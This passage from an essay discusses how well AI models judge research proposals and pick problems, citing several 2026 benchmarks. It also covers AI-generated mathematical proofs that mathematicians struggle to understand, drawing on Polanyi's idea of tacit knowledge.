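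For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion, scoring the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, chose it 60% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at a low one. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none did reliably better than chance. With 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five percentage points in either direction, so even Fable 5's best result is only narrowly better than guessing.

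Part of the models' poor performance had causes other than a lack of taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although their instructions included the rubric that told the human researchers not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69%, much closer to the human figure. The models also had no colleagues to talk to, whereas the humans reached their judgements by discussing every five prompts for an hour.

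When the researchers supplied examples of earlier preferences, the models often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A newcomer to a laboratory might do the same for a week or two, but usually finds out why the researcher likes those techniques.

Newer models do not seem to have closed the gap. According to Zvi, scores decline over time once a shortcut is removed, especially for OpenAI's models, eventually falling below chance. He suggests that this may reflect a different philosophy of research rather than worse judgement. Scores well below chance would support him, because a model whose choices were unrelated to the researchers' preferences would get about half the pairs right. To do reliably worse, it has to detect something that matters to the researchers and choose against it. Collins could still say that such a model does not share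 the community's standard, but that would not mean the model has no standard or a bad one.

Models do much better when an experiment can prove them right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested chose which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, ran them. A researcher who matched an expert's score with half the computing time counted as having twice the expert's taste. By this measure, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 showed 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempts, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

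Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Designing a study for a given question has fairly explicit standards, whereas choosing the question depends on what political scientists would find interesting.

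*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fits less neatly. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals using only literature available in 2025, and the researchers compared these with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. A field's general direction seems easy to infer from its literature, but its next specific step does not. Collins would expect this if scientists settle the next step in conversation before they publish it. However, the test only credits a model for predicting what people did, so a good idea that nobody else had would score badly.

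Ordinary offices have unstated standards too. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard expected of an employee. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it matches the pattern in the research tests, where models of the same generation do best when someone has already defined success.

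### Results without roots

A proof can be completely explicit and still leave people with little understanding. In July 2026, researchers using Fable announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns when polynomials can undo what other polynomials have done. Anyone with the right training can verify the counterexample with a short calculation, but the calculation doesn't show where the example came from. Chuma and colleagues report that the mathematician Terence Tao thought the construction looked like a "massive miracle" when presented this way. He then wrote what he called a "digestion" of it as an exercise for himself.

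Tao thinks this is part of a wider pattern. A solution to a famous problem normally leads to seminars, workshops and collaborations, and draws newcomers into the field. When a model produces the solution, the person who prompted it often cannot answer questions about it or give a talk on it, so less of this happens. Mathematicians now also avoid sharing promising questions for fear that someone else will solve them first. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, wrote that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem".

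Chuma and colleagues call such results *rootless explicit knowledge*, after Polanyi's thesis that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. They also suggest that a checked proof teaches so little because the checker confirms only that each step is valid, and the proof does not record which other steps the system considered or why it rejected them. Similarly, a chess student who has only the moves of a game cannot see which moves the player rejected, and needs to know them to learn to play that way.

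Some of these results do become part of what mathematicians understand. Tao's digestion is one way this happens, and Moshkovitz could evidently follow the Unique Games proof well enough to say what was new in it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein has since confirmed it with computer checks. Hardly anyone will read the shorter version either, but mathematicians have a better chance of finding the main ideas in it.

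Models can also help with the explaining, even though their accounts of their own methods are unreliable. A teacher needs a good explanation of why a theorem is true, and it doesn't have to describe how the model found the proof. Claude's description of carrying the 1 did not match how Claude adds, but it would still be a good way to teach a child to add.

The harder question is whether enough people will keep the skills that the explanations rely on. Chuma and colleagues cite two early studies. In one, after a few months of routine AI use, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths than before in colonoscopies done without it. In the other, programmers who learned a new software library with AI assistance understood it less well than those who learned it without. Neither study concerns mathematics, and the first covered only a few months. But both fit Polanyi's view that people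 preserve an unstated skill by practising it and passing it on by example, and that a written record cannot preserve it for them.

Chuma and colleagues propose a division of labour in which models generate results, a memory system like the one they built records how each result came about, and people judge what the results are worth. They conjecture that knowledge passed only among machines would never rise above the kind animals have. One could test part of this by giving one AI system a proof that another produced and no person has yet understood, then seeing whether it could extend the proof to new theorems or teach the method to a third system. If it could, the machines would be passing on a method without human help, though mathematicians who could not follow it would still have lost their part in the subject.
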